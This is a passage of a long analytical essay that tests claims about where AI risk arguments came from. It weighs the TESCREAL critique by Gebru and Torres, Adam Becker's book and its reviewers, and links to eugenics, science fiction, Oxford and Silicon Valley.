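Huxley, a British biologist, wanted humanity to become more than an improved version of itself. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular website based on the article, quotes his 1957 statement that the human species "can, if it wishes, transcend itself". Globaia also says he developed transhumanism while he was president of the British Eugenics Society. He was president from 1959 to 1962, so the dates are slightly off, but the connection is sound because he had been the society's vice-president as early as the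 1930s. A University of Fribourg series on TESCREAL also mentions the presidency, along with *Man and His Future*, a 1962 London meeting of Huxley and other scientists.

The second wave of eugenics replaced selective breeding with technology. Torres dates it to the arrival of genetic engineering in the 1970s, followed in the 1980s by talk of using nanotechnology to alter the body. Modern transhumanism appeared around 1990, when people combined these methods with Huxley's aim. The Extropians were the first group to organise around transhumanism.

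Torres describes singularitarianism as transhumanism with special emphasis on the intelligence explosion. Globaia dates the word to 1991 and the movement's bestseller, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, to 2005. Kurzweil lived in Massachusetts. Singularitarians took over an existing argument, since Good had published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965.

Gebru puts the most emphasis on Goertzel, an AI researcher. She hadn't considered him influential in her field until she read his 2007 book on AGI for the article. She then read his writing on cosmism, the hope that our successors will spread through the universe and re-engineer it. She told the audience that he wanted AGI in order to create "post-humans that are not even human". She had expected the link between eugenics and AGI to be indirect and was surprised to find one she considered direct.

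Torres credits Goertzel with naming AGI in 2007, but Globaia's claim that Goertzel popularized the term is safer, because Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, had used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud wrote the paper for a Foresight Institute conference in Palo Alto, so the term had an early audience in Silicon Valley, though he was writing about the danger of war between states.

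Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce before he opened FHI in Oxford. The Centre for Effective Altruism was founded there in 2011, and Torres dates the word "longtermism" to 2017. Gebru then traces the companies from DeepMind, which Google bought, to OpenAI, whose founders said they wanted a safer alternative, and to Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI for similar reasons.

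In the summary of *TESCREAL*, an encyclopedia-style entry, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s, traces its roots to twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, and says it has been enormously influential within Silicon Valley "since about 2015". By this account, the movement gained powerful followers in Silicon Valley roughly 25 years after it began. At the event, "Silicon Valley" came up only once, when Gebru paraphrased the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho as saying that many people there feel that only they can save the world.

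### California's own eugenics

At the event, Gebru did call California "the mecca of eugenics in the 20th century". She also said others had written about eugenicist undertones in AI, starting with John McCarthy and some of the people who coined the term "artificial intelligence". These remarks could support a much more local history.

California's record supports the description. Under a 1909 law, the state sterilized about 20,000 people, roughly a third of the recorded US total. Stanford's first president, David Starr Jordan, was a prominent eugenicist, as was the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman, who developed the best-known American IQ test. Terman's son Frederick later did as much as anyone to build the electronics industry around the university. William Shockley, who opened a pioneering semiconductor company in Mountain View in the 1950s, spent much of his later life campaigning for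 eugenics.

Gebru mentioned California as background and contrasted it with the direct link she had found in Goertzel, who was working on the other side of the country. She didn't argue that eugenics was part of Silicon Valley from the start, though a critic could argue this from the local history. To extend that history to AI risk arguments, someone would have to show that Omohundro, Yudkowsky or another author had used something from Terman or Shockley, not just that they had worked a few miles away several decades later.

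### Quotations, members, offices and money

Gebru and Torres support the lineage with several kinds of evidence, and some are much better than others at showing where an argument came from.

Globaia lists messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and others in which members worried that the media would brand transhumanists as "neo-eugenics". It also repeats a former effective altruist's account of PELTIV, a measure of people's expected long-term value that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. By her account, a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points, because only an IQ above 120 could earn any. People who worked on poverty or climate change scored low, and those who worked on AI scored highest.

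These examples show that some influential people in the movement held views, or tried practices, that a eugenicist would have recognised, but they can't show how common this was. Globaia cites Torres's own earlier work for the mailing list, and Torres described the first article in the Truthdig series as a catalogue of "some of the more egregious and shocking instances". Such a catalogue leaves out everyone who disagreed or never discussed race or IQ.

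Gebru and Torres also quote a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children, among the existential risks. They are right that the phrase comes from eugenics, but the quotation looks weaker in context, because Bostrom went on to say that genetic change is so slow that other developments would make the issue moot. The same paper treats badly programmed superintelligence as a far more serious danger, and its discussion of that danger doesn't depend on any claim about who has children.

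The acronym exists mainly because the groups share members. Torres told the audience that whenever the draft mentioned Bostrom, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, was a close colleague of Goertzel, had ties to the rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped found longtermism. Repeating this for one person after another made the article unmanageable. Gebru added that members of these groups go to the same conferences. The shared members and conferences are good evidence of a social network.

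Overlapping membership is much weaker evidence of a shared argument. Goertzel, the person who best connects transhumanism with the wish to build AGI, is an example. He endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and later became SIAI's director of research, so he was close to the people who developed AI risk arguments. But in 2010 he published an essay explaining why he rejected the strongest form of the argument that AGI would be a catastrophe. He called it the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that an AI without a proof of its friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity.

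Torres said that FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism had shared an office for many years. This probably helped turn effective altruists towards AI. However, nine of the eleven works that develop the core arguments came out before the centre opened in 2011, so the shared office is evidence of how the arguments spread rather than where they began.

Most of the funding they describe also came late, and some of it paid for building AI. Gebru pointed out that most of Anthropic's early funding came from Bankman-Fried, whom the Centre for Effective Altruism had encouraged to earn money and give it away. But he bought shares in Anthropic, which his bankrupt company's administrators later sold for more than a billion dollars. His investment supports her claim that effective altruists helped to create an AI company, but it does little to explain why anybody expects AI to kill people.

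Gebru's memories fit this chronology. More than ten years before the event, someone told her that Thiel had given the keynote at an effective altruism conference and had said AI was the most important thing to work on. She found the reasoning ridiculous, but the people who believed it were on the fringe and she could avoid them. She said they had come to the forefront of AI funding only "in the last few years". This is an account of the ideas' uptake by someone who was working in the field at the time.

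Gebru also thinks Musk warns of an apocalypse whenever he can't control the leading company, which would explain why he warns about AGI while trying to build it, a combination others call inconsistent. He gave such warnings when Google bought DeepMind, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and in 2023, when he signed a letter calling for a pause and then announced his own company, xAI. She exaggerates when she says he announced it "the next day", since the launch came several months after the letter. If the pattern holds, his warnings are poor evidence that AI is dangerous, but Bostrom's reasons, which Musk was repeating in 2014, don't depend on Musk's motives.

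The reading list on an older version of the DAIR page includes eugenics at University College London, where Galton endowed a professorship. Historians have documented this early period thoroughly, so Gebru and Torres can rely on their work, and the steps in the lineage furthest from AI are the best supported.

### From Huxley to the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a good test of the method because he is the most important person in the lineage who also wrote core AI risk arguments. Tracing the thesis back to Huxley would require a link from Huxley to Bostrom and another from Bostrom's transhumanism to the thesis.

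The link from Huxley, a leading eugenicist, to Bostrom is strong and explicit. In his 2005 history of transhumanism, Bostrom quoted Huxley's lines about humanity transcending itself and treated him as a predecessor.

*Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, which Torres wrote for Truthdig after finding Bostrom's 1996 email, extends the comparison to the present. Torres argued that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, the result would be "more or less indistinguishable" from what the old eugenicists wanted. This is a prediction about consequences, so whether it is right doesn't depend on whether Huxley influenced any longtermists.

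The link from Bostrom's transhumanism to the orthogonality thesis is much weaker. His argument in *The Superintelligent Will* goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence, in the sense he needs, is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.
2. Being good at choosing means doesn't tell an agent which ends to have. Bostrom refers here to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that reason alone can't produce a desire.
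3. Suppose Hume was wrong, and some beliefs about right and wrong do motivate anyone who holds them. An agent could still have other desires strong enough to outweigh that motivation.
4. So almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal.

None of these steps involves heredity, human enhancement or posthumans. Someone who finds transhumanism abhorrent could accept all of them, and a transhumanist could reject the third. If the argument has an ancestor, it is Hume's theory of motivation, which he wrote largely in France and published in 1739.

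The conclusion also fits badly with eugenics. Galton believed that talent, character and usefulness to society tend to run together in families, so he thought breeding for them would improve society. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect a more intelligent mind to be a better one. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because Galton was writing about people and Bostrom about all possible minds. But someone who accepts Bostrom's thesis has less reason to assume that raising intelligence improves the world.

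Gebru and Torres could reply that the inheritance is in the concept of intelligence itself. *First Monday* readers have taken up this point. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, says the TESCREAL bundle relies on the first eugenicists' conceptions of IQ and intelligence. The phrase "any level of intelligence" does suggest a single scale with everyone somewhere on it, as an IQ test does.

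The orthogonality thesis doesn't need that scale. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it would make no sense for the paper-clip machine. Bostrom could replace "intelligence" with a list of separate skills and say that a machine could be better than any human at chemistry, programming and persuasion and still have making paper clips as its only goal. The intelligence explosion is more vulnerable to the objection, because it needs some ability that grows with each redesign and makes the next one easier. But that ability is skill at designing machines, which need not be anything an IQ test measures.

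Connections of this kind are also easy to find. Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher founded much of modern statistics, and all three were committed eugenicists. Good, a British statistician, used their mathematics throughout his career. This chain from Galton to the intelligence explosion runs through fewer people than the one from Huxley to the AI companies, but it doesn't explain why Good thought a machine could design a better machine.

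Transhumanism probably influenced which questions Bostrom asked. People who hope to become posthuman have an obvious reason to wonder what a superhuman mind would want, a reason most philosophers in the 1990s didn't have. Torres also makes the good point that Bostrom's first paper on existential risks defined them in terms of transhumanism, and that a year later he added explicitly utilitarian reasons for caring about them.

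At the event, Torres mentioned an estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> future people, most of them digital, and compared it with the 1.3 billion people now living in multidimensional poverty. If a project lowered the chance of losing that future by one in 10<sup>40</sup>, which is far too little for anyone to measure, it would still save 10<sup>18</sup> people in expectation. That is more than 700 million times the number in poverty. A person who accepts this arithmetic will rank AI risk above nearly everything else, even if the risk is tiny.

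The number of people who could live in the future doesn't affect whether a machine will turn against us, though. Someone has to estimate the chance of disaster before including the 10<sup>58</sup> people in the calculation. Transhumanism helps to explain why Bostrom considered extinction so much worse than other catastrophes. It doesn't supply his reasons for thinking that AI could cause extinction, and people who care only about those alive today can find those reasons just as troubling.

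### Seven movements or one

Brennan objects that the acronym treats separate views as one ideology and questions whether the label is informative. In a harsher 2023 critique, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes compared the TESCREAL account to a conspiracy theory and said it ignores both transhumanism's left-wing tradition and the disagreements between the seven groups. Hughes, a sociologist who had run the World Transhumanist Association, belongs to the left wing of transhumanism.

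Gebru and Torres can answer part of this objection. They say they coined the acronym TESCREAL to save space, and the same few people do appear repeatedly in these movements. Globaia's notes on the article add that people associated with the ideologies don't all hold every view described, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. On that reading, a single counterexample, such as a socialist transhumanist, doesn't refute their argument.

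But at the event, Gebru and Torres had trouble saying what belief the seven ideologies share. Gebru thought the first four were transhumanist, but that rationalism and effective altruism didn't have to be. She suggested that some kind of utilitarian maximizing ran through all seven. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential but said people could be transhumanists, effective altruists or even longtermists without it. If neither transhumanism nor utilitarianism is essential, the seven are linked mostly by their history and members. That is enough for a history of a movement, but it makes it harder to explain any one belief, such as the belief that AI is dangerous, by the bundle as a whole.

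Some of the evidence against the bundle would also apply to many philosophy departments. Torres recounted that Yudkowsky once asked whether it would be worse for one person to endure fifty years of torture or for an unimaginably large number of people to get an eyelash in their eye. Yudkowsky chose the torture as the lesser evil, and Torres presented this as an alienated, robotic way of thinking. Perhaps it is, but moral philosophers have used repellent hypothetical cases for centuries, including Kant's case of the murderer at the door, to whom he claimed one may not lie.

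Torres said that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics, the type called liberal eugenics. Many transhumanists dispute this. They say that the old eugenicists relied on the state and on force, whereas they want to let individuals choose. Torres replied that a liberal programme would probably restrict freedom in practice. Choice is a real difference from compulsory sterilization, but the two movements still share what matters most to Gebru and Torres, the hope of taking over from natural evolution and producing superior beings.

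### Other histories of AI

The account is also incomplete as a history of the wish to build AGI, because both that wish and the fear of such machines are older than the movement that, according to Torres, launched the race. More than thirty years before the Extropians organised, McCarthy and his colleagues proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Turing had already told BBC listeners that machines would outstrip us.

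Gebru and Torres could reasonably answer that by the 1990s most AI researchers had given up on that ambition and were working on narrower problems, and that Goertzel and the founders of DeepMind revived it. The TESCREAL account would then be a history of the revival, and would fit the companies better than the field as a whole.

In Gebru's account, the people who supplied the technology had a different history from those who supplied the goal. Deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, came from researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, who had worked on neural networks for decades and, she said, hadn't been in the bundle. She said their field merged with the movement when DeepMind and OpenAI hired deep learning researchers.

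Torres was an active longtermist during the merger and took part in conversations about how to get people such as Hinton and Bengio to take superintelligence seriously, which Torres recalls as a huge struggle. This is some of the best evidence in the transcript because it comes from a witness and shows people in the movement bringing the arguments to the scientists.

It is less clear why the scientists changed their minds. Gebru suggested that Hinton had been influenced by his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and that Bengio went into "full-blown Doomer mode" after talking to Max Tegmark of FLI. Hinton and Bengio have both said that the abilities of recent language models persuaded them. Both explanations could be partly true, since a conversation with Tegmark might have affected Bengio much more just after the release of ChatGPT than it would have in 2015.

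Gebru's complaint about Hinton doesn't depend on this history. On CNN, he had dismissed her concerns about language models as minuscule compared with his own. She thinks fear of a future machine lets companies ignore the workers in Kenya who filtered ChatGPT's worst outputs. One of those workers said he lost his family because of the five months he spent on the job. Cegłowski had made a similar objection about surveillance.

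### How the thesis became a claim about Silicon Valley

People who retell the thesis have often changed which places it emphasizes. Globaia's field guide opens with "Silicon Valley is racing to build a machine smarter than any human" and only later mentions Huxley. A 2024 opinion piece in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, describes the first eugenicists as ranging "from the US to Nazi Germany" and says their ideas have returned as AGI, "promoted by Silicon Valley elites". The writer's own description includes Germany but not Britain, the home of Galton and Huxley, although the piece then quotes Gebru and Torres on the Anglo-American tradition.

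Headlines have done the same. An interview with Torres by R. U. Sirius, a veteran of Californian cyberculture, is titled *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* Dave Troy's article in *The Washington Spectator*, which the Truthdig essay mentions, is titled "Understanding TESCREAL—The Weird Ideologies Behind Silicon Valley's Rightward Turn". The investor Marc Andreessen described himself as a "TESCREAList" on Twitter, a joke that probably encouraged people to read the acronym as a name for what rich people in Silicon Valley believe.

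Each of these has some basis, since OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco and several of the movement's richest supporters made their money nearby.

Other retellings have changed the subject of Gebru and Torres's article, which asked why companies build AGI. Morris, in *What is TESCREALism*, focuses instead on the talk of risk. He says Gebru and Torres "most shockingly" reveal a gamble with everyone's lives, in the form of a "substantially Peter Thiel-funded" discourse about AI and existential risk. He is also out of date about the funding, because Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI alone was about ten times everything MIRI has recorded from Thiel's foundation.

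*Whose Safety?* presents Gebru and Torres as arguing that "the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement" are connected to the second wave of eugenics. That fairly summarises their work on prominent people and organisations in AI safety, but it is broader than the claim in their abstract, and a reader could take it to cover the arguments about AI risk as well as the movement. The paper also makes its own argument that the humanity the movement promises to save doesn't include Black and marginalized people, and that the threat of apocalypse makes members want to develop AGI first.

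Gebru and Torres don't say in the abstract or at the event that AI risk arguments came from Silicon Valley, but a reader who combines Morris's subject with Globaia's opening line will reach that conclusion. Torres has made this misunderstanding easier by calling the outlook "the worldview of Silicon Valley". Torres's biography on the website of Data & Society, a research institute, also credits the ideologies with launching and accelerating "Silicon Valley's race" to build AGI. But DeepMind, the first company in Gebru's account, started that race in London.

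## Becker, 2025 to 2026: science fiction, Oxford and Silicon Valley

Becker is a science journalist who has a doctorate in cosmology and lives in Berkeley. His subtitle includes the phrase "Silicon Valley's Crusade", but he traces the crusade's ideas mainly to science fiction and Christian prophecy, and he sets much of one chapter in Oxford. He mostly uses "Silicon Valley" to mean the people who now hold these ideas and pay to spread them.

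Becker criticizes a set of beliefs he calls "the ideology of technological salvation", whose followers expect superintelligent machines, settlements in space and an end to death. According to Kirkus Reviews, it combines transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism, extropianism, rationalism and the singularity, which is nearly the TESCREAL list.

AI risk is only one part of the beliefs Becker describes. He summarizes them, in a line Farrell quotes, as "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest". The AI risk argument supports the first two parts, but someone could accept it and still think it is a fantasy that technology will handle the rest.

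### The origins Becker has proposed

Becker gave his fullest account of the ideology's origins to the journalist Christopher Ketcham in 2025. Kritik Bakis' *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* (2025) reprints the long version of their conversation. In it, Becker says the ideology comes from early and mid-twentieth-century science fiction and from Christian movements that expected technology to bring about the second coming. He also mentions Russian cosmism, the French Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin, the Italian Futurist Marinetti and the technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to run society and whose members included Musk's grandfather.

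Becker gave a slightly different account to Hendrix (2025) in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, where the roots are eugenics and Christian millenarianism, "filtered through bad readings of science fiction". The publisher's description of his book lists "shallow futurism and racist pseudoscience". These accounts are compatible, but they only list influences. He doesn't say in either interview which influence produced which belief or where Bostrom or Kurzweil published, and he mentions neither Good nor Vinge.

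The shorter version of the Ketcham interview, Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, leaves out cosmism, Teilhard and the technocracy movement. It also cuts a long exchange about Oxford philosophers and mentions them only in the introduction. It keeps Becker's remark that the Bay Area is "ground zero", so a reader of this version could easily conclude that he thinks the ideas started there.

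The story he tells around that remark suggests otherwise. He first met many of the ideas in science fiction, in high school or earlier, and thinks he first heard of Kurzweil at college. He thought the ideas were bad but weren't gaining much support. Then technology billionaires took them seriously and started funding their advocates. When he moved to the Bay Area in about 2012, he was amazed at how widely people there accepted the ideas. His story describes how the ideas gained support, and it matches the dates of Thiel's and Musk's donations fairly well.

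Becker's one claim about the region's own past concerns politics. *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy* (Becker, 2025) describes the industry's move towards Donald Trump as "a homecoming" rather than a sudden shift. That would fit with California's history of eugenics, but it is not a claim about who first worried that machines might escape human control.

### Science fiction as a source

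In an extract from the book, published on the website Big Think, Becker (2025) describes a panel at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Someone asked what people could build to change and save the world, and Thiel recommended "the list of science fiction books from the '50s and '60s" as a menu. He mentioned the oceans, deserts, outer space, robots, nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI.

Becker points out that Thiel picked the middle and end of science fiction's Golden Age, when Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein dominated the field. Asimov wrote about robots and space empires. Clarke's two most famous novels have humans evolving into immortal, bodiless minds. Thiel's list stopped before most work by Ursula K. Le Guin and others who questioned what counts as progress, and well before the cyberpunk novelists of the 1980s, who asked how the rich might use computers to gain more money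 and power. Becker thinks this explains why Thiel's interest ends around 1969.

Thiel's answer is good evidence because he is an investor naming his own source in public. It also resembles Daub's cases, since Thiel kept the inventions and dropped the warnings. But if the Golden Age authors are the origin, it lies mostly outside the Bay Area. Their main magazine, *Astounding Science Fiction*, was published in New York. Asimov lived in New York and then Boston, and Clarke in London and then Ceylon. Heinlein moved to the hills near Santa Cruz, a short drive from Silicon Valley, but not until the mid-1960s.

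The extract is about hopes, though, and the Golden Age is an unlikely source of the fear. Asimov gave his robots built-in laws partly because he was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers. Those stories were already old. In Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill almost everyone.

Becker could make a better case that AI risk arguments come from science fiction by drawing on the AI risk literature itself. Turing ended his 1951 talk by comparing the machines' takeover to the one in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be our last invention, that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Vinge, a novelist, wrote in 1993 that writers of technically careful science fiction were among the first to notice the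 problem, because they couldn't imagine what came after superhuman intelligence.

So three of the earliest authors on the subject acknowledged fiction, and two of them were British. This supports Becker's claim about science fiction more than it supports his subtitle.

However, fiction better explains where the scenario came from than where the reasoning came from. A story in which machines take over gives no reason to expect that they will. To trace one of the four core arguments to fiction, a historian would need to find a story that contains the reasoning and show that the person who later made the argument knew the story. The Lem novel that Gray quoted against Cegłowski, in which an electronic brain demands its own expansion, contains part of the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, but a historian would still have to connect the novel to Omohundro or Yudkowsky.

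One candidate, *Dune* (1965), did come from the Bay Area. Frank Herbert wrote it while working for a San Francisco newspaper, and Becker guesses that Thiel's "development of the deserts" refers to it. In the novel's distant past, people destroyed all thinking machines in a war called the Butlerian Jihad, a name many readers take as a tribute to Samuel Butler. *Dune* appeared in the same year as Good's paper and well after Turing's talk, so it can't be the source of either, but it shows that the theme was present in San Francisco long before Thiel arrived.

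Farrell traces the arguments to analytic philosophy as well as science fiction, which seems right for Bostrom and Chalmers. He mentions Yudkowsky's 660,000-word *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* as a sign of the debt to fiction. But Yudkowsky began that novel in 2010, after he had published *Creating Friendly AI*, *Value Is Fragile* and his chapter for Bostrom, so it can't have been the source of his arguments, though it probably brought readers to them.

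### Trajan House

In his fourth chapter, "The Ethicist at the End of the Universe", Becker visits Trajan House in Oxford, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Global Priorities Institute and FHI. He describes it as a cross between an academic centre and a Silicon Valley start-up, with open-plan offices, snack bars, a gym, expensive furniture and a vegan cafeteria. He interviews the philosopher Toby Ord and FHI's Anders Sandberg, who is wearing a medallion with instructions for freezing his body after death. He does not interview William MacAskill, the other main Oxford advocate of longtermism, but he discusses MacAskill's book.

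The furniture is evidence of money and taste at the time of the visit. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* several years before these institutes moved into Trajan House, so the building doesn't show what kind of place produced the book. A start-up atmosphere also doesn't show which way the influence ran, because ideas could have spread from Oxford to California even if the office design came from California.

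Most of the chapter concerns Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He gave AI about one in ten, and nuclear war and climate change about one in a thousand each. By these estimates, AI is fifty times as dangerous as the other two combined, a ratio Becker told Ketcham was "nuts". In his own book, Becker argues that Ord and MacAskill are out of step with climate scientists. He also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that the people surveyed about AI risk are unrepresentative and the machine they are asked about is undefined.

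Becker's strongest objection is to the longtermist arithmetic about future people, and it comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. If the risk stays at one in six every century, the expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is 5/6 + (5/6)<sup>2</sup> + (5/6)<sup>3</sup> + …, which adds up to 5. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise the total to 6, a worthwhile gain, but one of a single century, not billions of years. To get the enormous numbers, longtermists have to assume that we live in a uniquely dangerous period and that risk will later fall almost to zero and stay there. Some of them expect a well-designed AGI to bring this about, but Thorstad finds little evidence for it.

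If Thorstad is right, longtermists have overestimated how much it matters to prevent an AI disaster compared with preventing malaria, for example. His objection doesn't show that the disaster is less likely. It also came partly from Oxford, where he had worked at the Global Priorities Institute, one of the institutes Becker visited.

Becker treats Oxford as a place where people write down the ideology, but also describes its philosophers as dependants of Silicon Valley. He used the phrase "kept intellectuals" in the Ketcham interview, and Ketcham applied it to Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom. When Ketcham asked whether the three knew better and were being paid to please billionaires, Becker said no. He called them "one hundred percent true believers", and thought the money had probably affected them without their noticing, because believing something is easier when it helps you get paid.

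We can partly test Becker's explanation by date, and it fits Ord and MacAskill better than Bostrom. Bostrom published his paper-clip argument in 2003, two years before FHI existed, and FHI's early money came mostly from Martin's school. Ord and MacAskill published their books after Moskovitz's foundation had become a major funder of their circle. Ord had also begun as a campaigner for giving to the world's poorest people and turned to existential risk later. Becker's explanation requires that order, but we would also expect it if Bostrom, Ord's colleague at FHI, had persuaded him.

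Effective altruists have complained that Becker says little about the movement's work on malaria and poverty, or about how much of their income Ord and MacAskill give away. Their giving makes greed an unlikely motive, but it doesn't fully answer Becker, because a philosopher who lives frugally can still want his institute to survive.

The rest of the chapter is about the movement's influence, and the events it covers all happened after 2014. Becker describes Open Philanthropy's purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for the movement, MacAskill's attempt to introduce Bankman-Fried to Musk, the movement's links with American security think tanks, and an effective altruist's failed campaign for Congress. He ends this part with the 2023 statement, signed by Altman, Bostrom, Ord and Yudkowsky among others, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside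 pandemics and nuclear war.

### Which of his evidence bears on origin

| Evidence | Example | Use for finding an origin |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Ord and Sandberg | Useful if the person recalls how an argument began |
| Site visits | Trajan House | None for works written before the visit |
| Biography | The early death of Kurzweil's father | A motive for one person's hopes |
| Readings of fiction | Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Useful if the author of an argument had read the story |
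| Funding | Moskovitz's money in Oxford | Useful only if the money came before the text |
| Scientific objections | Mars, computer chips, the nature of intelligence | None |

Becker has the most expertise in the last kind of evidence, and reviewers have praised it most. Karpf, in *Book Review*, admired the chapter on Kurzweil, who thinks technological change is speeding up exponentially. Becker answers that the acceleration is partly an effect of memory. When people list the great inventions of history, they remember recent ones in more detail, so the gaps between inventions seem to shrink toward the present. A list made in 1900 would have shown the same pattern. Becker adds that exponential trends end, including the one in computer chips.

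This damages Kurzweil's forecast but not Good's argument, which doesn't depend on any historical trend. Another of Becker's objections does apply to Good. He told Duran, in *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, that the singularity depends on treating intelligence as a single quantity, like a number on a dial, and on assuming that more of it lets a machine build a more intelligent one. Good's argument depends only on the second assumption, and only for skill at designing machines, and whether that assumption holds is an engineering question.

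His remarks about existing systems are less durable. He told Ketcham in 2025 that language models have no model of the world and can only predict a plausible next word. Science News repeats his story that ChatGPT told him people could see the Eiffel Tower from Spain. That mistake is evidence about one version of ChatGPT, and later versions may not repeat it.

Becker separates the history of the singularity idea from his scientific objections to it. When Duran asked whether the singularity was a real milestone or a new messianism, Becker agreed with believers that looking like a religion doesn't make an idea wrong, but said this idea looks like a religion and is also wrong. He is less open than Cegłowski to the charge of the genetic fallacy, because his objections to Kurzweil would stand even if his account of science fiction were mistaken.

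### What reviewers made of it

Favourable reviewers have tended to attribute all the ideas in the book to Silicon Valley. Tushnet, in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, calls the book a tour through "the dumb things that rich white men in Silicon Valley believe". Karpf recommends it for introducing students to the TESCREAL bundle without frightening them with the acronym, and says Becker covers the people and ideas that "drive Silicon Valley thinking".

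Karpf's own list of those people includes five thinkers: Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Kurzweil, MacAskill and Ord. Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord made their names at Oxford, and Kurzweil wrote his main books in Massachusetts. Karpf also lists five rich men who support the thinkers and are supported by them: Andreessen, Musk, Bankman-Fried, Altman and Thiel. Most of these made their money in or around the Bay Area. Karpf wasn't trying to sort anyone by geography, but his division between thinkers and backers is also largely a geographic one.

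Farrell is also favourable, and more careful about place. He says the ideology's "animating culture centers on the Bay Area", but that Vinge in the 1990s and Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in the 2000s largely developed the ideas, drawing on earlier ones. Vinge was in San Diego, and Yudkowsky spent the first half of the 2000s in Georgia. Farrell also says the rationalists and longtermists who founded OpenAI persuaded rich people in Silicon Valley to fund it, so in his account the ideas came before the funders.

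Farrell is less hostile than Becker to the believers. He compares them to the alchemists who won the support of Emperor Rudolf II in Prague, but he also recalls the sociologist Max Weber's theory that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to work and save, and that their savings funded early capitalism. Farrell suggests that a strange hope of eternal life may similarly have led people to fund language models that would otherwise have looked like a waste of money. He also finds that Becker says little about Washington, where officials in the Biden administration restricted exports of computer chips to China partly because they expected self-improving AI soon.

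In the fiercest review, *The penalty of Adams*, Milan Ćirković (2026) calls Becker's book a "strongly ideologically charged pamphlet". Ćirković is a Belgrade astronomer who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom. He objects most to the book's attack on the study of existential risk, arguing that people who go extinct can't pursue any future, including the one Becker wants. He also calls Becker a Californian by "residence/ideological vocation", much as critics of Bostrom call his outlook Californian, though the label is little evidence of who is right in either case.

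Ćirković defends transhumanism, and he helped to publish Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in one of the movement's most important books, yet in his review he calls most fear of AI "unsupported nonsense". He thinks people wrongly assume that the next step in evolution must wipe out the previous one. Bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells, and birds and lizards survived the rise of mammals. These examples show that replacement isn't inevitable, but plenty of species have died out when a more capable one arrived, and the AI risk argument concerns a machine's goals more than its place in evolution. Still, his position is hard to explain if fear of AI simply comes with the ideology, because he shares the movement's hopes without sharing that fear.

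### Who makes the argument in 2026

Becker addressed people who predict doom more directly in the autumn of 2025, in a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for *The Atlantic*, headlined "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Religion News Service quotes his claim that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as people who think superintelligence will solve all our problems. On this view, even sincere warnings help AI companies, much as Daub thinks apocalyptic claims support their valuations.

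Talking with Becker about the same book in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf joked that rationalism is to Silicon Valley as Scientology is to Hollywood. The comparison is better than he may have intended, because Scientology's forerunner, Dianetics, came from science fiction and started outside Hollywood. L. Ron Hubbard launched it in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1950 and opened his first foundation in New Jersey, and famous members from Hollywood joined later.

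Since then, the people making the argument have changed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others in a paper on the dangers of AI. The same month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this warning had spread when so many others had not.

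OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, so a critic now has much better evidence than Cegłowski had in 2016 for saying that people in the Bay Area make the AI risk argument. But a letter from 2026 is evidence about today's authors and their employers. It doesn't show that the argument began in the Bay Area, because Good wrote his paper outside California and Bostrom was working outside it in 2003. Even some of the argument's current proponents are based elsewhere, since Hinton and Bengio made their careers in Toronto and Montreal.

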